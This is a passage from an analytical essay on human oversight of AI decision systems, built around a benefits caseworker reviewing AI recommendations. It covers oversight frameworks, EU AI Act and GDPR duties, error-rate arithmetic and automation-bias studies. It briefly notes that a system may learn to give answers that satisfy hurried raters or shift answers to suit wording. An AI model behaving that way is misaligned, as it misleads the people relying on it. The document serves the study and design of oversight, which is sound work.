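| Field | Is this case within the range of the tests? | The caseworker, once the provider has stated the range |
| Opinion | Does the system give the same answer when she asks again, or asks neutrally? | The caseworker alone, if she can put questions to the system |
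| Trustworthiness | What did the training reward? | Only the provider, though an evaluator can test for the effects |
| Consistency | Do independently built systems agree? | The caseworker can compare answers, but only providers or an evaluator can show independence |
| Backup evidence | Can she open the sources, and do they support the claim? | The caseworker alone for quotations and dates, a specialist for medical inferences |

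An overall accuracy figure isn't enough to show whether an AI system can be relied on as an expert. Suppose an evaluator tests the system on 1,000 files, and 900 of them belong to people who could work. A system that rejected every claim would be right 90 per cent of the time, but would wrongly reject all 100 people who couldn't work. The office should ask how many eligible people the system rejected. It should also ask who decided which answers were right. If the evaluator counted an answer as right whenever it matched the original assessor's, the test measured agreement with assessors, whose advice tribunals have sometimes overturned. The office also needs to reassess the system whenever the provider changes it.

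To answer the field question, the provider might state that the tests covered typed records of back injuries. The caseworker can then see that the man's depression and any handwritten notes weren't covered. She can't rely on the recommendation to show this, since the system may write just as fluently about a condition it wasn't tested on.

With a human expert, the opinion question is about what the person said. A language model may give different answers to the same question, or change its answer to suit the wording. The caseworker could ask how long the file suggests the man can sit, without mentioning the recommendation. She should do this in a new session, because earlier messages can affect the answer. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis with no lead-in, it replied that it had no information, but after questions about inductive risk it produced several paragraphs.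 If the answer changes, the caseworker has reason to doubt both versions, but she learns less from a consistent answer, because a system that misreads a letter may misread it the same way each time. As the lawyers found, asking the system whether it is sure does not replace this check.

An AI system has no fee to earn, so its trustworthiness depends on its training and instructions. If the developers trained it to predict the office's past decisions, it will have learned the office's habitual mistakes as well. If they trained it on ratings from people in a hurry, it may have learned to give answers that satisfy such people. The caseworker can't discover any of this from the output. The provider knows how the system was trained but has a product to sell, so it would be better if an outside evaluator also measured how often reviewers accept the system's wrong answers.

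Agreement between AI systems, like agreement between doctors, is evidence that they are right only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Two products with different names may run on the same underlying model. An evaluator can test for independence by giving both systems yes-or-no questions with known answers and counting how often both are wrong. If each system is wrong on 10 questions in every 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only about 1, and they will be right about 99 per cent of the time when they agree. If both are wrong on 8, that figure falls to about 92 per cent, barely better than the 90 per cent that one system achieves alone.

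The caseworker can do most about the last question, provided the office lets her open the file. She should trace the quotation to the physiotherapist's letter and read what comes before and after it. Some of the wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiments came with supporting fragments picked from the passage, which made them hard to catch even for evaluators who checked the passage. The system's explanation of its own conclusion isn't a source in this sense, because it is more output from the same system.

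## What makes human oversight meaningful

Letting the caseworker open the file doesn't guarantee she will read it. With 60 more recommendations waiting, she might approve each one after ten seconds, and the office could still truthfully tell the warehouse worker that a person had decided his claim. Critics worry that a nominal check like this mainly makes a bad system look acceptable. Researchers and legislators try to rule out such checks by requiring oversight to be "effective" or "meaningful", words they tend to use interchangeably.

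### Taking part in a decision and being able to correct it

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the important difference between human oversight roles is what happens if the person does nothing. They think the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop", which people who work on AI often use, hide this difference. Someone in the loop has a constitutive role, because the process can't produce a decision without them. Someone on the loop has a corrective role, because the process produces decisions by itself but the person can prevent or change them. Baum and Laux compare a constitutive role to a gate and a corrective role to a switch.

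The caseworker is a gate, since the office doesn't reject a claim until she approves the recommendation. If the office changed its software to send a rejection letter after 48 hours unless she stopped it, she would see the same page, but she would now be a switch. If she were then off sick for a week, the claimant would lose his income, whereas under the old arrangement he would just have waited longer for an answer. An influential scale of automation puts these two arrangements at adjacent levels, 5 and 6, as if the second gave the machine only slightly more authority. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role has changed in kind.

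Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and is in a position to do so, in order to substantially reduce the risks it creates. They treat this as a corrective role with requirements beyond taking part in the decision process. A caseworker takes part whenever the software requires her click, even if she never thinks about what she is approving, but that alone doesn't make her an overseer. An overseer who lets a sound decision go through has still done her job if she was watching and would have stopped a bad one.

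The caseworker has two jobs, processing claims and catching bad recommendations. The same click on "approve" completes both, so an office can easily mistake one for the other. If she clears 60 claims a day, her manager knows she is fast, but not whether she would have stopped a wrong recommendation. Baum and Laux accept that one person may have to do both jobs, but warn of conflicts of interest and of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself.

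They also distinguish between people who form their own judgement alongside a system and people who think through it. In their example, a clinician oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. Over long use, its predictions have reshaped her idea of what a dangerous patient looks like, and she still relies on that idea when she overrides an alert. Something similar could happen to a caseworker who has read little except one-page summaries for two years. She might still read carefully, but she would look for what the summaries usually include. Her agreement with the system would be less independent, and so weaker evidence that it was right.

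### Removing one condition at a time

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it.
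- Self-control: she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Suppose the warehouse worker's file contains a psychiatrist's letter, so the AI system's statement that he has had no psychiatric treatment is false. A caseworker who meets all four conditions finds the letter and stops the rejection.

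Without causal power, the caseworker still finds the letter and clicks "reject recommendation", but the payments department closed the claim last night and nobody reads her entry. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, like a stop button that doesn't work. In their account, an unattractive option can still be real. If rejecting a recommendation means filling in a four-page form, the caseworker has causal power, although she may not use it much.

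If she lacks epistemic access, her button works but she sees only the one-page recommendation, which doesn't mention the letter. She can't pick this claim out from the others, and if the system is usually right, overturning recommendations at random would do more harm than good. Epistemic access requires her to know what her own actions will lead to, though not everything about the case. For example, rejecting the recommendation makes sense if the claim then goes to a doctor, but is pointless if it goes back to the same system.

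A caseworker lacks self-control if, for example, she has the letter open on her screen but doesn't take it in because it is her seventieth file of the day and she slept for three hours. Sterz and colleagues also mention people who are drunk or having a seizure. Their most useful example is a job overseeing self-driving vehicles where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. The overseer is not at fault, because the job's design makes it impossible to do well.

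Without fitting intentions, the caseworker reads and understands the letter but approves the rejection anyway because her bonus depends on how many claims she closes. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme case of a racist who oversees university admissions and overturns high rankings for people of colour. They also describe an ordinary conflict, in which a human resources manager has to correct unfair shortlists while inviting only the candidates who look best on paper. A caseworker who blocked every rejection out of sympathy for claimants would prevent some injustices but ignore the public's interest in paying only people who qualify.

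Actual failures are harder to classify. The official who told Harrington's review that they didn't know enough to overrule the assessors had the formal power to do so but seems to have lacked epistemic access. But staff also tended to neglect the extra evidence claimants sent in, and exhaustion or indifference could explain that as easily as ignorance of medicine.

This account is close to circular. Sterz and colleagues say that overseers know enough if they know enough to achieve their objectives, so anyone who meets all the conditions is bound to be fairly effective. They admit that words like "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague, but argue that different systems need different kinds of oversight. A factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions tool may only need someone who can disregard its advice. This is reasonable, but it means that an office can't use the account to work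 out how much knowledge is enough. The account is more useful for diagnosing failures. For example, an office that knows its caseworkers lack causal power can avoid spending money on training them to spot errors they can't correct.

Sterz and colleagues think a competent person is more likely to gain the necessary knowledge, keep her attention on the task and use her power well, but competence is not a separate condition. On this view, medical expertise matters because of what it lets an overseer notice and do. If she could notice a problem by comparing two documents, she wouldn't need medical expertise for that problem.

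The first three conditions are also what Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility, so they summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that a caseworker who couldn't see the file or change the outcome isn't morally responsible for the wrong decision, even if her name is on it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. This suggests that having a choice affects how people see their own part in an accident, but it doesn't show that giving them a choice prevents accidents. An organisation can still blame people who had no meaningful choice. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or managers.

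### From one overseer to an organisation

Sterz and colleagues mostly describe one person at work. Gaube and colleagues build on their conditions but look at the whole organisation. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that somebody has to assign the role and train the person who fills it. If a colleague glances at the caseworker's screen and happens to notice a mistake, the office can't count that as oversight.

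On their account, oversight can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, for example when it can't read a scanned file and returns it without a recommendation. In error detection, a person recognises that an output is inadequate and decides whether to override it. This is harder because a wrong recommendation may look just like a right one. Synergy requires people to correct enough wrong outputs, and leave enough right ones alone, that person and system together do better than either would alone.

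An overseer can detect many errors without achieving synergy. Suppose a system is right about 90 claims in 100, and a caseworker corrects 6 of the 10 wrong ones but overturns 8 of the right ones. The office ends up with 88 right decisions, two fewer than if it had used the system alone. A manager who counted only the errors she caught would overrate her work.

For a non-expert, though, handover may be harder than some kinds of error detection. The caseworker can notice that a quotation comes from the wrong patient's letter, but if the system fails on the file, she can't assess the man's back herself, as a surgeon could. She can only collect the documents and refer them to someone who can decide, so an office can't rely on her to take over when the system fails.

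Gaube and colleagues also think effective oversight often needs at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for problems across many cases and can lead to retraining the system or changing the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report about one patient, a system designer watches for a gradual decline in the system's performance, and a compliance officer can order retraining.

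The caseworker belongs to the real-time layer, where some errors are almost impossible to see. If the system gives everyone with depression two points too few, each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. An analyst who compared a thousand recommendations with the results of tribunal appeals might find the pattern without knowing more about medicine than the caseworker, but probably too late to help the warehouse worker. Baum and Laux point out that reviewing decisions after they have taken effect can change only future ones.

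Baum and Laux also describe anticipatory oversight, in which people set limits in advance on what the system may do and revise them as they learn how it behaves. The office could block the system from recommending rejection of any claim whose file contains handwritten notes. They think this approach may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast for anybody to correct each action. It depends on someone guessing correctly where the system will go wrong, so the office would still need people to look at individual files.

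Extra layers of oversight can make up for the caseworker's conflicting jobs, because a reviewer with no claims to clear has no reason to hurry them through. But adding overseers doesn't automatically increase oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they saw a risk that responsibility would become diffuse. Harrington found a similar "decision gap" in the British job centres. Each overseer needs a defined task and a way to pass on problems they can't solve.

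### What European law requires

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists many high-risk systems by use, including those that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, so a system like the caseworker's would generally be high-risk in an EU country. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances. Sterz and colleagues match them to their own conditions:

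| What the overseer must be able to do under Article 14(4) | Condition in Sterz and colleagues | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation | Epistemic access | The caseworker knows that it often misreads handwriting |
| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Epistemic access and self-control | She knows that she is likely to skim a page after 50 correct ones |
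| (c) Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access | She knows that "no psychiatric treatment" means only that the system found none |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control | She can reject the recommendation, and the office acts on her decision |
| (e) Intervene in its operation or stop it safely | Causal power and self-control | She can halt a batch of letters that looks wrong |

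The list contains little that corresponds directly to fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues also find it uneven. The stop button is very specific, while "understand the relevant capacities and limitations" is vague. The list includes automation bias but omits other biases and exhaustion. Article 14(4) also mentions the system's output but not its input. This omission could be serious for the caseworker, who might interpret the page perfectly and never learn that the system hadn't received the psychiatrist's letter.

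Article 26(2) requires the deployer, here the benefits office, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The office can't do this alone, because it needs information from the provider about how the system fails. The provider may not have that information either, if it built the system on another company's language model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in software that ranks job applicants, and concludes that the resulting lack of transparency can make it hard for a deployer to maintain meaningful oversight.

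As of October 2026, regulators can't yet enforce these duties. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a week earlier and postponed them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems embedded in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The Omnibus left the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, since its list of amendments skips from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27.

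The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. These are supposed to explain in detail how providers can comply, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirements. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. Systems already in use by the relevant date will generally fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate provision covers systems that public authorities use. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will eventually have to decide what "effective" oversight means, whatever the standards contain.

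The Omnibus weakened a more general duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that this doesn't remove the separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems. An office could therefore give all its staff an introductory course on AI and still breach Article 26(2) once it applies.

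### When a decision counts as automated

Data protection law addresses the same problem by restricting decisions that people have no real part in. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies across the EU, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented.

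Baum and Laux read the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop. On that reading, a caseworker who approves everything might satisfy it just by being a necessary step, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires her to be capable of correcting the system. They conclude that a well-run corrective arrangement could protect people better than a nominal human decision. Their reading of the wording seems right, but it understates how strong the GDPR is in practice. European data protection regulators have long advised that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

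The EU's Court of Justice has also made it harder for organisations to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person sign off on them. In *SCHUFA*, a case about a German credit agency, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on the score. A benefits recommendation that staff almost always follow might count in the same way, though the case concerned only credit.

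Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics). The Act doesn't specify what the human involved has to know.

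California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making are more specific. For a person's involvement to count, that person must know how to interpret and use the system's output, must review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. These rules apply to businesses, so they wouldn't cover a public benefits office, but they describe the caseworker's problem well. A caseworker who saw only the one-page recommendation would struggle to analyse other relevant information, and one who had to follow the recommendation would lack the required authority.

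### How much medicine the caseworker must know

None of these laws settles how much an overseer must know about the subject. The Californian test comes closest, but an overseer can know how to interpret a points total without knowing whether the man deserved those points. The AI Act requires "necessary" competence but does not specify what it is necessary for.

On a strict reading, the caseworker would have to be able to judge for herself whether the man's back allows seated work, so the office would need a doctor for every claim. On a lenient reading, she would only have to understand the software and the page in front of her. Staff who met that standard could still approve a recommendation that contained an obvious medical mistake or left out half of the man's illness.

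A more workable reading, between these, is that she needs enough knowledge to recognise when a recommendation is doubtful and to choose a sensible response. This fits Sterz and colleagues' definition of epistemic access, which requires her to know about a risk and an action that would reduce it, such as referring the claim to a doctor. It also fits Article 14(4), which includes the option of not using the system's output in a particular case, because she can set a recommendation aside without being able to write a better one.

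This would let a non-expert legally oversee medical recommendations, provided she can tell which ones to refer, and it isn't obvious that she can. Anyone can learn to recognise a misattributed quotation, but a plausible sentence about a damaged disc may look suspicious only to somebody who has treated that injury. The office would have to test whether she notices enough of the wrong recommendations, and none of these laws sets a pass mark.

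## The competence non-expert overseers need

An office could set its own pass mark by requiring that the caseworker's review lead to fewer wrong decisions than accepting every recommendation would. That depends on how many of the AI system's errors she corrects and how many of its right recommendations she overrides.

### When overriding helps

Suppose every recommendation is a yes or a no, so that overturning a wrong one always gives the right decision and overturning a right one always gives a wrong decision. Call the system's error rate *e*, the share of its errors that the overseer catches *s*, and the share of its right outputs that she wrongly overrides *f*. The errors she misses make up *e*(1 − *s*) of all decisions, and the right outputs she spoils add another (1 − *e*)*f*. Together they give:

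final error rate = *e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without her, the error rate would be *e*. She removes *e*·*s* and adds (1 − *e*)·*f*, so she helps only if:

*e*·*s* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. The caseworker corrects 40 per cent of the errors, or 20 of the 50. She also overrides 3 per cent of the 950 right recommendations, which adds 28.5 errors on average. The office ends up with 58.5 wrong decisions, an error rate of 5.85 per cent, compared with 50 without her review. If she overrides only 1 per cent of the right recommendations, she adds 9.5 errors and the error rate falls to 3.95 per cent. Her review reduces errors only if she overrides less than about 2.1 per cent of the right recommendations.

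Even if the caseworker spoils only 3 per cent of right recommendations, she can do more harm than good, because this system produces 19 right recommendations for every wrong one. To improve the results, her rate of catching errors has to be more than 19 times her rate of spoiling right recommendations. The threshold would be four times for a system that is wrong 20 per cent of the time and 99 times for one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. An overseer who improves a poor system can therefore make a good one worse while working in the same way.

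In other words, she helps if more than half of the recommendations she overrides were wrong. A doctor could review a sample of the claims in which she overruled the system and count how many of the system's recommendations were wrong. The count would leave out the errors she missed, but the office would learn whether her overrides do more good than harm.

The formula treats all wrong decisions as equally bad, but the office may disagree. Suppose all the recommendations are rejections, and leaving a sick person without an income is twice as bad as paying somebody who could work. The office should then keep her even if she overrides 3 per cent of the correct rejections, because correcting 20 wrong rejections outweighs making 28.5 undeserved payments. It would be better for the office to decide this weighting openly than to leave it to each caseworker's sympathies.

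Gaube and colleagues point out that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, as well as on the overseer's ability. The caseworker might spot every quotation from the wrong patient's letter but miss every mistaken inference about backs. If wrong quotations and similar slips caused 40 per cent of the system's errors, she could catch that 40 per cent while spoiling almost no correct recommendations, provided she overrode a recommendation only when the slip changed the result. The error rate would fall to about 3 per cent. She would lose this advantage if she also began overriding medical conclusions because they looked odd to her.

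### Experienced tutors and novices

More knowledge of the subject ought to help an overseer catch errors, but it may also make her more willing to overrule a system that is right. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online participants who were not tutors. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which meant praising something specific and crediting effort over ability, so "Good job" would fail. After the same short training, each participant judged 20 replies without AI advice and 80 with it, in four formats. The researchers set the advice to be right 80 per cent of the time.

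| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without AI advice | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right answers with AI advice | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Rejected the advice when it was right | 18.1% | 10.8% |

The last three rows average the four formats with AI advice. (The overall averages in the paper, such as 66.0 and 74.4 per cent for following wrong advice, also include the round without it.)

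The novices followed the AI more than the tutors did and missed more of its errors, but still did better overall. Out of every 100 pieces of advice, the tutors corrected about 6 that were wrong and overrode about 14 that were right, while the novices corrected about 4 and wrongly overrode about 9. Both groups did better with the AI than without it, but neither matched the 80 per cent that the AI would have scored alone.

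About 30 per cent of the tutors' overrides corrected an error, only slightly below the novices' 32 per cent and above the 20 per cent expected from overriding at random. The tutors lost more than the novices mainly because they overrode more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its participants received advice that was right 75 per cent of the time, and about two-thirds of their overrides replaced correct advice.

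Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate on this task than the novices, despite their training, so the result doesn't show that expertise makes people worse overseers. Chen and colleagues suggest that scepticism or confidence in their own expertise led the tutors to reject good advice. That fits the figures, but the groups also differed in other ways, such as average age, which was 22 for the tutors and 39 for the novices.

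Wrong advice misled both groups. On the cases that the AI got wrong, seeing its answer raised the tutors' error rate from 52 to 70 per cent and the novices' from 54 to 80 per cent. The AI's mistakes were also concentrated in cases that people found hard. Without advice, the tutors were wrong on only 25 per cent of the cases that the AI got right, compared with 52 per cent of those it got wrong. An overseer is therefore likely to be weakest on many of the cases where the system needs correcting.

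Chen and colleagues ask whether such decisions need a person at all, and suggest that a majority vote among several language models might do better. When they tried this, adding two models to the best one raised accuracy only from 88.4 to 88.9 per cent. All three models came from OpenAI and may well have made many of the same mistakes.

### Misleading advice in art and dermatology

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, examined how wrong AI advice affects people's performance, using public data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. In one study, 244 non-experts made 24 judgements about art. In another, 223 professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology made 24 judgements about skin conditions. Participants in both answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, which was misleading in five cases.

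In those five cases, the non-experts' share of right answers fell from 51.2 to 34.0 per cent after the advice, while the professionals' fell from 51.0 to 43.9 per cent. These figures do not show that expertise more than halved the damage, because nobody took part in both tasks. The similar starting scores do not make the groups comparable, since one group was answering five art questions and the other was judging five skin conditions. The wrong advice may also have been more convincing in one study than in the other. Liu rightly treats the gap as descriptive only. To find out whether medical knowledge protects people from bad advice, researchers would have to give experts and non-experts the same cases with the same wrong answers.

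The professionals also seem to have resisted advice whether it was right or wrong. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67 per cent for the art participants. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted the correction only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the art participants. Among the art participants, those who did best in the five misleading cases tended to do worse in the other 19. Somebody who rejects most advice will catch wrong outputs but also overturn correct ones, so a high rate of catching errors does not by itself show good judgement.

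*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 80 per cent of cases when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81 and 25 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82 and 46 per cent for very experienced ones.

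This is better evidence that experience helps, though even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. Everyone in the study was a radiologist, so it doesn't show how a caseworker would do. It does show why the office shouldn't test its overseers only on correct recommendations, because the three groups' results on those were almost identical.

### Automation bias and being aware of it

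Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, usually takes two forms, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In an error of omission, people fail to act because the system raised no alert. The caseworker would make one if she never looked for a psychiatrist's letter because the page reported no psychiatric treatment. In an error of commission, people act on wrong guidance, as she would if she approved a rejection that relied on another patient's letter. Checking every quotation on the page protects her only against errors of commission.

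Automation bias depends partly on effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI-labelled suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Reliable systems can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. As an office's system improves, its overseers need to be more discriminating but have less reason to pay attention.

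Some experiments may exaggerate automation bias by using participants who don't care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it, while the other four studies, which didn't find the bias, all used experts on tasks that suited their work. Experts doing familiar work have both more knowledge and more motivation than online workers, so the comparison can't show which protected them. The caseworker at least has the motivation, because the decision is part of her job.

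People can also distrust a machine too much, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988. They say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify people. The caseworker could read the notice, pass a quiz and still approve her sixtieth recommendation of the day after only ten seconds' review.

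Being aware of automation bias is different from being less prone to it, because many of its causes have little to do with what the overseer knows about herself. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, task complexity, screen design and whether she has to answer for the result. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the office controls the workload. Halving her queue might make her less prone to automation bias without making her more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so providers should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely. This reading is sensible, though the article's wording about awareness is weaker.

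Training in how to evaluate AI output doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered critical evaluation of its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

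A later trial had more success with warnings about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors worked on six cases, and three of the recommendations they saw contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each recommendation that combined ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The trial can't separate the effects of the two aids because the doctors saw them together, but the traffic light did show which recommendations to check more closely.

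Liu's reanalysis separates self-knowledge from performance more directly. In a study of logical reasoning with 249 participants, those who had misjudged their own performance became about a third more accurate at judging it after a tutorial. But the tutorial made no detectable difference to how well participants did when the AI's advice was wrong.

Warnings can also make people override too many correct recommendations. Suppose the caseworker catches 40 per cent of errors and overrides 1 per cent of correct recommendations, which gives the office its 3.95 per cent error rate. A vivid course on automation bias makes her more suspicious, and she now catches 50 per cent of errors but overrides 3 per cent of correct recommendations. The error rate rises to 5.35 per cent, even though she catches more errors. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act may even encourage providers to design for this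 kind of overcorrection, because it mentions the tendency to trust AI too much but not the tendency to trust it too little.

### What a non-expert can learn

A caseworker can learn where her system tends to fail more quickly than she can learn medicine. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) suggest two measures for deciding which failures to teach. Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fall within a group of cases. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in that group divided by the number of right ones.

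Suppose 100 of the office's 1,000 files contain handwritten notes, and the system gets 25 of them wrong, along with 25 of the other 900. Handwritten files then have a coverage of 50 per cent, because they account for 25 of the 50 errors, and an error ratio of 25 to 75, or 0.33. This is well worth teaching the caseworker, because a tenth of the files contain half of the errors. But she shouldn't override every recommendation on handwritten files, because she would correct 25 and spoil 75. Overriding a whole group makes sense only if its error ratio is above 1. Below that, a known failure is a reason to read the file more carefully or refer it to a specialist.

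Stringham and colleagues tested whether people can use such lessons. They asked 20 participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use an AI model to answer each of 20 test questions. They then taught them about the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting when the model would fail. Accuracy in predicting failures rose from 13 to 87 per cent on questions about global facts, but fell from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios, apparently because participants applied descriptions that didn't fit the questions. The questions were the same both times and there was no untaught group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

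An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues found that teaching people about a language model's failures didn't make them more accurate when they used it to answer questions. The two results are compatible, because someone can be right to distrust an answer and still not know the correct one. The caseworker will often be in this position.

Lessons about failures also go out of date. Stringham and colleagues found five topics in school mathematics in which GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong at least a third of the time, and these accounted for 38 per cent of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one such topic, which accounted for 11 per cent of its errors. If other systems improve in the same way, their remaining errors will be more scattered and harder to describe to a caseworker.

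People adjust slowly when a system changes. In the chess study that Liu reanalysed, the accuracy of one group's AI advice dropped from 80 to 20 per cent after 20 rounds. The players' share of good moves fell from 70 to 21 per cent over the next five rounds and recovered only to 33 per cent in the five after that, although the quality of their own first choices did not drop comparably. The office should therefore warn caseworkers whenever the provider updates the system.

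A caseworker also needs to know the base rate, meaning how often the system is wrong about files like the one in front of her. Suppose an odd turn of phrase appears in 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones. If the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, then in 1,000 recommendations the phrase will appear in 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. A recommendation that contains it is still right about three times out of four. If the system is wrong 20 per cent of the time, a recommendation that contains the phrase is probably wrong. A caseworker who doesn't know the error rate can't tell whether the phrase is a reason to overrule the system or only to keep reading.

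Providers often report accuracy in a form that doesn't help with this. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises the question of what a score of 85 per cent on a standard benchmark would mean to an everyday user, and recommends simpler summaries of expected performance. The office could tell its caseworkers that the system gets 1 typed file in 36 wrong and 1 handwritten file in 4. It should also tell them which conditions and documents the tests covered, because caseworkers have no base rate for files outside that range.

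Caseworkers can use old claims whose correct outcomes the office already knows to practise deciding when to doubt a recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers' training include cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong. The exercise also needs plenty of correct recommendations, or people may learn to object every time.

Some evidence suggests that training of this general kind works. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a target-identification task in which they could change their answer after getting advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets had studied military technology and AI, but they had also chosen a military career and expected to use such systems in combat, so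 Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that the training made the difference.

### Learning to talk with experts

A slower way to become a better overseer is to spend time with people who know the subject. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it fluently without being able to do it. A caseworker with interactional expertise in back injuries could discuss a spine with a surgeon and understand the answers, even though she couldn't examine one herself.

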